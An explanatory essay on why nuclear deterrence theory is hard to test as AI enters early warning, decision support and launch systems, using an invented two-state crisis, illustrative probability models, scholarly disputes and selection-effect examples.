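# Why deterrence theories are hard to test when AI enters nuclear crises

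## What deterrence theory claims and what AI might change

Nuclear deterrence theory is about how states use the threat of nuclear retaliation to keep one another from attacking. Scholars laid most of its foundations between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, according to the Wikipedia article *Deterrence theory*. They wrote about human leaders who weigh costs, read an opponent's signals and choose what to do. Militaries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence and plan operations, and the United States is considering how much AI to use in the systems that warn of nuclear attack. Whether the old theories still hold under these conditions is an open question, and researchers have complained for years that they have little evidence to answer it.

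James Johnson, a scholar of international security then at Dublin City University, wrote in a 2021 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that "there is little research" on how theories of escalation and deterrence might apply or be tested in an age of AI. He listed two notable exceptions, both about cyber conflict, in the journal article behind the essay, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020). He credited wargames with some insight but called the debate as a whole largely theoretical and speculative. He nevertheless concluded that classical deterrence theories no longer apply once AI is involved, which is a stronger claim than a speculative literature can support.

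Five years later, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" because states have barely begun to bring AI into their nuclear forces (Horowitz, 2026). He thought it hard to make a strong empirical claim about the effects, "or even a weak one".

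### The theory in one invented crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, Norland and Estmark, quarrel over an island that Norland holds. Estmark gathers landing craft, and Norland's president warns that a landing will bring retaliation, possibly nuclear. This is deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs its gain. If Estmark lands troops anyway and Norland threatens to strike unless they leave, this second threat is compellence, which aims to make someone act or give something up. In practice, the two quickly become hard to separate, because Norland would by then be using the same threat to push the troops out and to stop more from coming.

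In the simplest version of the theory, Norland's first warning works if Estmark's leaders believe that

P(Norland carries out the threat) × cost of the punishment > P(the landing succeeds) × value of the island.

Suppose they value the island at 10 units, give the landing an 80 percent chance of success and put the harm from a nuclear strike at 1,000. The right-hand side is then 8, so they should not invade if they see more than a 0.8 percent chance that Norland would carry out its threat. A threat that is almost unbelievable can therefore still deter if the punishment is terrible enough, and a tiny shift in belief can change the decision. Norland can also lower the right-hand side by fortifying the island until a landing would probably fail, which theorists call denial, as opposed to punishment. Outsiders cannot directly observe any of the beliefs in the inequality.

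A threat is credible if the opponent believes the threatening state would carry it out. Estmark has a second-strike capability: it keeps some of its missiles on trucks and in submarines, where enough of them would survive a nuclear attack to destroy Norland in return. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a leader who carried out a nuclear threat against a state with this capability would invite a devastating reply, so a rational opponent has reason to doubt the threat. The stigma on using nuclear weapons at all adds to the doubt. Johnson's article sets three conditions for a deterrent threat to work: both sides must reason about costs, the opponent must believe the threatening state has the means and will to act, and the message must get through, together with an assurance that compliance will end the matter. His example of such an assurance is John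 F. Kennedy's public pledge in 1962 not to invade Cuba.

Norland's president can get around the credibility problem through brinkmanship, which means pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. She can put bombers in the air and send warships close to Estmark's, knowing that each step raises the chance of a collision or a panicked shot that neither government ordered. Estmark then has to believe only that the crisis might get out of control, which is much easier to believe than that the president would choose nuclear war.

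How dangerous that is depends on crisis stability, which exists when neither side gains by striking first. If Estmark's generals think Norland could destroy their launchers in the first hour, they have a reason to fire early. Norland's generals can work this out, which gives them a reason to fire even earlier. Johnson calls this loop the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", a term from the economist Thomas Schelling.

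Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can also happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose Norland bombs a coastal radar to protect its ships. Estmark's nuclear warning network also relies on that radar, and its leaders mistake the raid for the start of an attack on their missiles. For Norland, this is inadvertent escalation, which an actor neither foresees nor intends. Some real systems also have both nuclear and non-nuclear roles. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) point out in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and that Russia's Iskander system fires missiles with either kind of warhead. They distinguish inadvertent escalation from accidental escalation, which results from mistaken or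 unauthorized acts.

### Five roles for AI

Public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons usually starts with a machine that decides on its own to launch, an idea governments find easy to disavow, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes. This is one of at least five possible roles for AI, and each is relevant to a different part of deterrence theory.

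Militaries could use AI in early warning of missile attacks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American systems that already detect and track launches semi-automatically, while human operators interpret the results. Machine learning could compare a suspected launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or spot a failing sensor. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Deterrence theory assumes that a person judges whether an alarm is real and has time to do so. AI could lengthen or shorten that time. Horowitz notes that faster detection could give the decision-maker some extra minutes, but a military that trusted the software completely might also remove the watch officers who would have caught its mistakes. Engineers would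 have to train such software on simulated attacks because there is no large set of real ones to use.

Further along, a decision-support system gives a human decision-maker assessments, forecasts or recommended actions. Estmark's president might read on a screen that Norland's bombers are probably bluffing. She still makes the decision, but she now relies on software to interpret her opponent, so the assumptions at stake are that a human judges the situation and that each side can read the other's signals. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect such systems to do well on physical questions, such as where a missile will land, and badly on intentions and national resolve, which a deterrent threat is supposed to communicate. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) add that AI could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots and flood them with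 information during a crisis.

Deterrence theory assumes that a country's nuclear forces would survive an attack, and AI could weaken that assumption by helping an enemy find and track them. Drones could follow missile trucks, and sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines, with algorithms combining the data fast enough to aim weapons. Experts dispute whether this would work, but believing that it works may affect crisis stability as much as its actual performance. Johnson argues that a capability that merely seems to endanger second-strike forces undermines deterrence, even if its owner never meant to use it that way.

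Autonomous conventional weapons, such as drones and uncrewed boats that choose routes or targets without an operator, make signals harder to read. When one of Norland's uncrewed boats rams an Estmark patrol vessel, Estmark has to guess whether somebody ordered the ramming, the boat malfunctioned, or the software did something nobody in Norland anticipated. Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is, and that a state will struggle to prove that an incident involving software was an accident. This uncertainty especially weakens brinkmanship, which relies on each side's sense of how much risk the other has chosen to run. Autonomous weapons also leave leaders less time to decide. A government that fears losing a very fast conventional war may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or may give commanders launch authority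 in advance. Such weapons also threaten survivable forces if they can reach missile trucks or command posts.

Automated launch deliberately removes human judgment from the last step. The usual precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system, or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimeter passed launch authority to a lower-level official if it detected an attack and could not reach the leadership. It therefore kept a human in the chain, and it ran on fixed rules, not machine learning. Accounts differ on how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Automated launch could appeal to a state like Norland if nobody believes that its president would carry out the threat, because the launch would no longer depend on the president. But this makes the threat more credible only if Estmark believes that the system exists and would work, which is hard for Norland to prove.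 Norland will not show its source code, for fear of revealing a weakness, and it has an incentive to claim a system that it never built.

Evidence about one of these roles does not transfer to the others. If officers trust missile-detection software too much, that is no reason to think submarines have become easier to find.

### What a test requires

Testing a claim about AI and deterrence requires a prediction that could fail, and many claims do not provide one as stated. Johnson writes, for instance, that uncertainty about an AI capability could strengthen deterrence if the opponent overestimates the capability and weaken it if the opponent underestimates it. This is sensible, but any result would fit it unless someone measures the opponent's estimate before seeing how the opponent behaves.

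The supposed cause must also vary, which means crises must differ in whether or how much they involve AI. The outcome must be observable, which is a problem for deterrence because when it succeeds, nothing happens. If Estmark's landing craft stay in port, the threat may have worked, or Estmark's leaders may never have meant to sail. Finally, the cases being compared must be alike in other ways. Horowitz expects the states that are least sure of their second-strike forces to take the greatest risks with AI. If he is right, crises involving heavily automated states would look more dangerous than others even if the automation did no harm, because those states were already more fearful.

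Experiments solve the comparison problem by assigning the cause at random. A researcher might have officers play the island crisis many times and toss a coin to decide which teams get an AI adviser. Internal validity is the extent to which the result is due to the factor the researcher varied. It would be poor if the AI adviser also supplied facts that the other teams never saw, since those facts could explain the difference. External validity is the extent to which the result holds outside the study, in this case in a real nuclear crisis, where heads of government would be making decisions with their own cities at stake. Researchers often gain one kind of validity by giving up some of the other, because the controls that isolate a cause also make the setting more artificial.

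Two terms describe how people may misuse a machine's advice. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In an experiment that Horowitz cites, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable, though imperfect, automated aid. The participants without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even against their training and other, fully valid indicators. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz writes of a "trust gap" and mentions surveys in which soldiers calling for air support preferred aircraft with a crew on board to drones of identical capability. (People fly such drones remotely, so this is a relative of algorithm aversion more than a case of it.)

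Both definitions refer to accuracy, which is hard to measure in the nuclear setting. In a laboratory experiment, researchers know how often the aid is wrong. Early-warning operators can count false alarms, but nobody knows how well software trained on simulated attacks would recognize a real one, so nobody can say how much trust in it would be too much.

### Three different gaps

Unlike Horowitz, Johnson was mainly pointing to a shortage of studies, which researchers can remedy by doing more of them. Johnson could cite wargames, and researchers have since added survey experiments on automated threats and simulated crises played by language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text. Some topics still have few studies. SIPRI researchers wrote in 2025 that the effect of AI outside nuclear systems on the risk of nuclear escalation remained "relatively underexplored".

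No crisis between nuclear powers has ended in a nuclear exchange, with or without AI, so even a larger literature would have no cases of that outcome to study. Milder outcomes are also scarce. According to an analysis from CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, truly inadvertent wars are rare, and history has few conflicts that policymakers did not authorize. Direct fighting between nuclear powers is uncommon too, and Perry World House treats the few days of combat between India and Pakistan in May 2025 as a rare instance.

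Horowitz's complaint is about the technology, much of which is secret or not yet in service. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that using AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to using it for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of command systems. The missing systems may enter service in time, but outsiders may still not be able to see how they work, because the states that field them have strong reasons to hide this.

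There are too few studies, and running more would solve only part of the problem. A careful experiment can establish how people treat an AI system invented for the study, but it can't show whether that system resembles the one in Estmark's command bunker, because Estmark keeps the relevant facts secret.

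## What the theories predict about AI

Scholars have used deterrence theory to argue both that AI makes nuclear war more likely and that AI makes it less likely. Both conclusions usually follow from their premises, and Horowitz, who compares the two cases, finds logical arguments for each. Without data to decide between them, scholars disagree mostly about assumptions, so it helps to identify the exact assumption behind each pair of conflicting predictions.

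### Do automated threats prevent wars or cause them?

Brinkmanship relies on what Thomas Schelling called the "threat that leaves something to chance". *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) uses this idea to analyze wars fought with AI.

Automating part of the launch decision might strengthen such a threat, because it would then depend less on the nerve of Norland's president. The usual objection is that a system built to launch more readily will also start wars that nobody wanted. Both claims can be true, and a small model with illustrative numbers shows how the two effects trade off.

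Suppose Norland demands that Estmark pull back its troops. Estmark gains 1 unit if it stands firm and nothing happens, loses 100 if Norland carries out the threat, and gets 0 if it yields. If p is the chance that Norland carries out the threat, standing firm is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p.

This drops below zero once p passes 1/101, or about 1 percent, and from then on Estmark should yield.

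If automation raises p from 0.5 percent to 2 percent, a target with exactly these stakes and an accurate idea of p would switch from standing firm to yielding. Real targets differ in their stakes and their beliefs about p, so only some would switch. Suppose 40 percent of targets yielded before automation, and every crisis carries a 0.1 percent chance of accidental war whether or not the target yields. Assume for now that automation does not change this chance. The total risk of war is then the share of targets standing firm multiplied by p, plus the accident risk.

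| Case | Targets that yield | p | Total risk of war per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40% | 0.5% | 0.60 × 0.5% + 0.1% = 0.4% |
| After automation, modest response | 70% | 2% | 0.30 × 2% + 0.1% = 0.7% |
| After automation, strong response | 95% | 2% | 0.05 × 2% + 0.1% = 0.2% |

The same automated system nearly doubles the risk of war in one case and halves it in the other. Because p, the chance of war when a target stands firm, has risen fourfold, automation makes war less likely only if the share of targets standing firm falls from 60 percent to below 15 percent. Nobody has measured how many governments would yield to an automated threat. Survey experiments on such threats give a first indication, but the participants' own cities were not at risk.

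The accident risk is no better known. If automation raised it from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, the total could not fall below its old level even if every target yielded. Making the software safer might not help either. Robert Jervis, another theorist of nuclear strategy, compared brinkmanship to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other. Better brakes, he argued, would only let them drive faster to be equally frightening. Johnson applies the point to AI in nuclear command systems and expects both sides to adjust until they reach the level of danger they want. If he is right, the risk of war depends partly on what leaders choose, so engineers can't calculate it from the software's error rate.

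### Do better sensors calm leaders or expose their missiles?

Optimists about AI tend to think of sensors that watch for incoming missiles. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) suggests that AI could help a country like China, which lacks the warning networks of the United States and Russia, tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one and avoid reacting to false alarms. Pessimists tend to think of sensors that search for the other side's hidden launchers. *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2025), a review, collects several warnings about these sensors, including one from Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator.

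Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, two scholars associated with the Carnegie Endowment, argued in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI's power to give one state total dominance will stay limited as long as its nuclear rivals keep a secure second strike. Their prediction therefore depends heavily on the disputed question of whether those rivals' launchers could survive a first strike.

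Horowitz doubts that AI alone can take away a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to track all the missile trucks across a large country at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move. At sea, small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. These are engineering obstacles, and Horowitz concedes that the danger would grow if batteries, communications and AI all improved faster than most experts expect.

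Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, makes a more fundamental objection in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Lin explains in detail. Sensor data may be wrong or planted, and collecting more of it doesn't reveal which parts to ignore. An analyst needs a theory about which sensors to disbelieve, and any data that might support the theory are open to the same doubt. Computation is also a problem, because many arrangements of forces can fit the same sensor readings. For example, twenty launchers can be spread over a hundred garages, one to a garage, in more than 10²⁰ ways. Each new reading rules out some arrangements, but the software must reconcile it with every other reading before the launchers move, and Geist argues that this work grows faster than militaries can add computing power.

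Lin, who admires the book, points out the limits of this argument. The computer science result covers the worst possible case, and ordinary battlefield problems may be much easier. Approximate answers also take far less computation than exact ones. But they may not help much an attacker planning a disarming strike, since an answer that misses two of twenty launchers leaves two that can still fire.

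Geist also argues that Estmark would respond. It knows its own trucks better than Norland does and can test decoys against simulated attacks before using them. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. Karadeniz (2025), in another review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes what he calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine faked radio signals, deepfakes and physical objects designed to fool image-recognition software. Geist had leaned this way earlier. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) judged that technologies of misdirection were prevailing over efforts to make the whole battlefield visible.

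So the predictions about launchers divide on whether AI helps the seeker more than the hider. Neither Norland nor Estmark would publish the score.

Even if the hider wins, stability is not guaranteed. Geist's book acknowledges that AI could have a huge effect on stability without making retaliatory forces vulnerable. An abstract for the British International Studies Association's June 2026 conference describes AI-driven deception similarly but concludes that it undermines crisis stability by eroding trust in signals. The effect may depend largely on what the deception hides. Decoy trucks give Norland a reason not to attack Estmark's missiles, because it can't be sure of destroying them, but fake launch signals leave it unsure whether an attack has already begun.

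### Does uncertainty make leaders cautious?

Horowitz expects militaries and leaders to be slow to rely on AI they doubt, because militaries want systems that work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. In a 2021 article, Johnson warns that leaders who fear an opponent's AI can find their missiles feel pressure to launch the missiles before losing them. This fear may be exaggerated, since Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often based on outdated or inaccurate projections.

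A simple calculation shows where the two part. Let F be what Estmark expects to lose in a war it starts, and S what it expects to lose in a war that Norland starts. If there is no war, it loses nothing. Firing first is then the better choice only if Estmark's leaders put the chance of an attack by Norland above F/S. When their missiles would survive an attack, going first gains little. With F at 95 and S at 100, they would have to be 95 percent sure that Norland was about to strike. If they thought that going first would hold the loss to 60, they would need to be only 60 percent sure. (These figures are illustrative too.)

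Leaders who doubt their own AI have a reason to wait, because a first strike guided by unreliable software might fail. Fear of the opponent's AI makes waiting look more dangerous. The prediction that AI will make leaders more cautious therefore assumes that they mostly worry about their own systems, while the prediction that it will make them more likely to strike first assumes that they mostly worry about the other side's. A real leader would probably worry about both, and nobody has measured which worry is stronger.

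Johnson is mainly concerned with inadvertent escalation. He takes three causes of it from the political scientist Barry Posen and asks how AI affects each. The first is the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to protect itself can threaten others. Norland may buy AI-guided drones to defend its ships, but Estmark sees drones that could hunt its missile trucks. The second is the fog of war, the confusion about what is happening in a conflict. Johnson expects AI to worsen this confusion by flooding leaders with information, some of it fake, while leaving them less time to think. The third is offensive military doctrine. A military that plans to attack command networks early is more likely to hit one with a nuclear role, as Norland did with the coastal radar. AI makes such attacks faster and more precise.

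Each mechanism is plausible, but Johnson doesn't say how strong any of them is or when it would outweigh the benefits. Later in the same article, he proposes using AI in early warning to reduce the fog of war and lower the risk of inadvertent escalation, although he earlier argues that AI thickens that fog. Both effects may be real, but without knowing their relative size, we can't tell whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. Johnson also describes the effect of the new disinformation techniques in a nuclear crisis as "empirically untested".

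### Horowitz's framework

Horowitz suggests that the optimists and the pessimists may each be right at a different time. He compares how effective people believe a technology is with how effective it really is.

Early in a technology's life, people trust it more than its performance warrants. Many inventions disappoint at this stage and never enter service, which does little harm. Overconfidence becomes dangerous when a military fields such a technology anyway and its operators stop looking for errors. In one of Horowitz's examples, American Patriot missile units in 2003 had false confidence in the system's friend-or-foe identification, which led to friendly fire.

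Disappointment then leads people to trust the technology less than its performance warrants. The technology keeps improving, but people who remember its failures refuse to rely on it. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loaders already existed. In a nuclear crisis, people might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. With more experience, people's trust comes to match the technology's performance, a stage Horowitz calls calibration.

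He presents the curve as notional, since some products, such as DVD players, never went through a hype phase, and accidents can set adoption back. He thinks slightly too much distrust might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias. He sees the greatest danger in a moderate pace of research. Fast progress makes the software reliable sooner, and slow progress keeps it out of service, but at a moderate pace enthusiasm is high enough for deployment while the software still has serious faults.

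The other part of the framework predicts which states will take the risks. A state that is confident in its second-strike capability gains little from a faster or more automatic response, so it can do without unreliable software. A state that fears losing its missiles or its leaders in the first minutes of a war has more reason to risk using it. Horowitz thinks this may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, and he expects North Korea or even Pakistan to be more tempted.

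Russia is harder to classify. It has shown interest in nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and bombers, yet it also has a very large arsenal, much of it on trucks and submarines. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's perceived conventional weakness, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That explanation is reasonable, but it adds a second variable. With two variables and only nine nuclear-armed states, an analyst could explain almost any pattern after the fact.

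A fair test would require ranking states by confidence in their second strike before looking at their AI programs. It would count against the prediction if the United States removed people from early warning, or crews from its nuclear bombers, before more vulnerable states did. It would also count against the prediction if North Korea or Pakistan could build such systems and chose not to. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon gives nuclear AI low priority, which fits the prediction but is weak evidence because ordinary military caution would explain it equally well.

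Horowitz also offers a rival explanation, that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may like algorithms because fewer people could then disobey a launch order. Both explanations point to Russia and North Korea. To separate them, researchers would need a democracy that doubts its second-strike capability or an autocracy that is confident in its own, and there may be very few of either among the nine nuclear states.

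The three stages of the life cycle would also be wrong if experienced operators trusted bad software as much as beginners do, or if belief and performance never converged. Researchers could check this with ordinary military software long before they had data on nuclear systems.

### Does "deterrence" mean the same thing in Moscow?

Most of these predictions assume that both sides understand deterrence in roughly the same way, but Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that Russia and the West do not. Western deterrence centers on a threat to respond if the opponent attacks. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, means something closer to "strategic restraining". It covers a continuous effort in peace and war that combines nuclear, conventional, diplomatic and informational measures, including early action to hold an opponent back. Some of this would count as compellence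 under the definitions used here.

The two traditions also differ on how clear to be with an adversary. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy statement stresses keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, while Zatsepina describes a Western preference for transparency. Russian strategists also practice reflexive control, which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent reasons its way to the choice Russia wants.

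Suppose Estmark follows the Russian tradition and moves missile units forward early in the island crisis to restrain Norland. Norland's decision-support software, built on Western assumptions, reports that Estmark is preparing to attack. The software has worked as designed, but its designers were wrong about how Estmark practices deterrence. Zatsepina expects AI to amplify such misunderstandings.

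Zatsepina's evidence comes from Russian doctrine, official statements and the scholarly literature, and she makes no empirical claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. The evidence supports her point that Russian and Western strategic concepts differ, but it doesn't show that software would misread Russia more often than people do. She cites research finding that Western analysts already tend to project their own strategic thinking onto Moscow, and a system trained on Russian military writing might even correct that tendency. Zatsepina judges that the evidence points toward instability because the optimistic scenarios depend on transparent algorithms and mutual trust, which are rare. But the pessimistic scenarios also depend on assumptions, for example that leaders would defer to the software's interpretation.

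Her argument nevertheless makes the theory harder to test. The result of the brinkmanship model depended on the share of targets that yield, and a researcher who estimated that share from American participants would have little basis for applying it to Russian leaders. *The Elusive Search for Strategic Stability* (2026) raises a related difficulty: Cold War ideas of stability assumed two main players, and there are now nine nuclear-armed states. A move that Norland intends for Estmark may alarm a third country with its own missiles and idea of deterrence.

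### Can deterrence theory be wrong?

Critics charge that nothing could refute deterrence theory. Its defenders can say that a threat worked if no attack follows, and that the threat was not credible or the attacker was irrational if one does. The opposite predictions about AI make the charge more serious, because neither outcome can test a theory that allows both.

The long absence of nuclear war could be due to luck, so it doesn't establish that deterrence works. Zatsepina takes it to suggest that deterrence provides a practical, if contested, logic of restraint, or at least that states behave as though it does. It would be equally premature to reject the theory. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the journal roundtable that includes Horowitz's article, comes close to doing so when it states that "the assumptions of rationality and deterrence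 no longer hold".

The charge is fair against deterrence theory as a general outlook, but a version with stated parameters can fail a test. In the brinkmanship model, a target with the stated stakes should yield if it believes p is 2 percent. If most such targets stood firm, the model would be wrong about how they decide. Its defenders could claim afterwards that the targets secretly cared more about the island, but a researcher can rule out that explanation by fixing or measuring the stakes beforehand.

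Johnson's 2024 article contains another pair of claims that could be tested against each other, two readings of the stability–instability paradox. This is the idea that when neither side can win a nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight small wars. On the "red-line" reading, fear of nuclear war limits the fighting, so small clashes carry a negligible risk of all-out nuclear war. On the brinkmanship reading, which Johnson favors, every such clash carries some risk of nuclear escalation that nobody can remove, and states exploit this risk to win concessions.

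Counting nuclear wars would be a very slow way to choose between these readings. At a risk of 0.4 percent per crisis, the starting figure in the model above, there would be about an 82 percent chance of no nuclear war in fifty crises. It would take roughly 750 crises to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. Behavior short of war could be more informative. The red-line reading predicts that leaders will treat small clashes as fairly safe, while the brinkmanship reading predicts that they will deliberately use the danger of losing control to pressure each other. But Johnson cites a warning from Francesco Bailo and Benjamin Goldsmith that researchers often interpret such evidence through the theory itself and draw heavily on two rivalries, the American–Soviet and the Indian–Pakistani.

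### What fictional scenarios can do

Johnson responds to the lack of data by writing fiction. In his "flash war" of 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel at 6:30 a.m. and sinks it. Cyberattacks and fake media follow. At 7:20, an American decision-support system classifies Chinese military movements as a serious threat and recommends a show of force, and the White House sends an uncrewed bomber over the Taiwan Strait. China's system warns of a possible American strike and, at 7:45, recommends hitting American forces first with conventional weapons. Chinese leaders agree within five minutes. By 7:55, the American system is recommending a limited nuclear response. The nuclear exchange that follows kills millions, although neither side has used fully autonomous weapons.

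In a second scenario, Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier. The United States bombs a naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. China believes its deterrent is under attack and sets off a nuclear device high above the ocean near Hawaii.

Johnson requires such stories to use technology that exists or is in development and to follow a clear theoretical logic. He admits that the method relies on "non-falsifiable hypotheses" and can encourage groupthink or magical thinking about technology. Yet he also writes that his scenarios support the brinkmanship reading and expand the evidence on the paradox. That claims too much, because he chose the assumptions, the events and the endings. An author who believed in the red-line reading could have written a president who waited an hour and called Beijing. Johnson also doesn't pair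 either story with a version of the same crisis without AI.

The scenarios can still show that a path from a collision at sea to nuclear war is coherent, and what would have to happen along it. In the flash war scenario, Chinese leaders must accept a machine's advice to attack the United States after considering it for five minutes. A researcher could present that decision to experienced officers, giving some five minutes and others an hour. Some would be told that the advice came from software, and others that it came from their staff.

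## The historical record

Johnson turned to fiction because history contains no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and no government has used one in war since. Scholars of deterrence therefore lacked an example of the failure they most wanted to explain long before AI became a concern. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the British defense institute RUSI, describes the empirical base of nuclear theory as thin, consisting of a few crises, theoretical models and limited wargames.

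Deterrence successes are not much easier to study. Researchers have to decide whether a threat worked or nobody meant to attack, as with Estmark's idle landing craft, before they can count a case as a success, and they have disagreed widely.

### Thirty-four successes or two

The best-known dispute began in 1984, when Huth and Russett, in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, assembled 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third state tried to deter the attack. Scholars call this extended immediate deterrence, extended because the defender is protecting another state and immediate because the challenger has already made its threat. Deterrence tended to succeed when the defender had close economic and political ties with the state it was protecting, and when the local military balance favored the defender. Neither nuclear weapons nor a military alliance was systematically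 associated with success. In a later version of the data, Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in 58 cases.

Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, re-examined the same cases and rejected most of them. According to Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, they accepted only 10 as real attempts at deterrence and found at most two successes among them. They rejected most of the others because they saw too little evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the defender seriously meant to fight.

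The two teams agreed on what deterrence is but not on how to tell what a government intends. Huth and Russett relied on visible behavior, such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted documents and historical context. For example, they cited historians who considered Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946 purely diplomatic. Huth and Russett replied in *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990) that British intelligence had reported Soviet military movements that March, which they thought were consistent with a possible attack. The case doesn't belong in the data if the historians are right, but if Huth and Russett read the reports correctly, deterrence may have prevented a war.

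Huth and Russett added that the documents Lebow and Stein wanted are not available for a number of crises. They also defended their model's record, noting that the 1988 version predicted 84 percent of outcomes correctly. If one accepts the coding, the model did better than always guessing "success", which would have been right in 34 of 58 cases, or 59 percent.

Scholars sometimes agree on the facts of a case but disagree about whether deterrence succeeded. In 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin, and the Western powers supplied the city by air until the blockade ended. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, writing earlier, scored this as an American failure, while Huth and Russett scored it as a success. Huth and Russett explained such differences by noting that they studied only the deterrence of military force, not of every hostile act. Fearon points out that many crises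 also end in a bargain, which is neither a success nor a failure in these terms. If Norland's warning keeps Estmark's army at home but Norland then hands over half the island, the classical theory has no rule for scoring the result.

### How a good deterrent comes to look useless

Fearon argues that better coding would not have settled the dispute, because challengers choose which crises to start. A state that expects resistance will usually start a crisis only if it cares a great deal about the outcome, and another warning is unlikely to stop such a state. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs because the observed cases are not a random sample.

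An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. In 200 quarrels between a would-be attacker and a small state, the small state has a powerful ally in half. In each group of 100, 80 of the would-be attackers are opportunists looking for an easy gain and 20 are determined. Once a crisis has begun and the defending side has issued a warning, 80 percent of the opportunists and 20 percent of the determined attackers back down, whether or not the small state has an ally.

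| | No ally | Powerful ally |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who start a crisis | 60 of 80 | 5 of 80 |
| Determined attackers who start a crisis | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Crises that enter the data | 80 | 20 |
| Challengers who back down after a warning | 52 | 7 |
| Attacks | 28 | 13 |
| Apparent success rate of warnings | 65% | 35% |

The ally cuts the number of attacks by more than half. But a researcher who studied only the crises would find that warnings worked 65 percent of the time without an ally and 35 percent of the time with one, and might conclude that allies weaken deterrence. The alliance had already deterred most of the opportunists before a crisis began, so their disputes never entered the data.

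Fearon finds this pattern in two crises involving Germany. In 1903 Germany used warships to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting no resistance from the United States. Theodore Roosevelt massed a fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. He probably would not have gone to war, but Germany settled for arbitration. In July 1914 German leaders backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia knowing that Russia might fight, and the chancellor apparently thought the odds were about even. Russia's mobilization was a much more believable signal than Roosevelt's warnings, but it failed because Germany had accepted the risk before the crisis began.

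Two crises can illustrate the argument but not establish it. Lebow and Stein offer a rival explanation, that leaders under strong pressure to act misjudge or ignore warnings. Both explanations predict that warnings will seldom work in the cases Lebow and Stein kept. Later statistical work gives Fearon some support. *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence*, which covers crises from 1895 to 1985 and tries to correct for selection, found that alliances were a more reliable predictor than earlier studies had assumed. Signorino and Tarar (2006) argue that a statistical model has to follow the sequence of choices in the theory, because standard regressions mislead when states anticipate each other's reactions. In *General Deterrence between Enduring Rivals*, Huth and Russett (1993) turned to an earlier stage and asked when long-standing rivals start disputes.

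### Do nuclear weapons prevent wars?

Researchers can also avoid this problem by comparing pairs of states, with and without nuclear weapons, over many years, so that peaceful years are counted too. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) does this and finds that the odds of war are much lower when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars are more likely when only one does.

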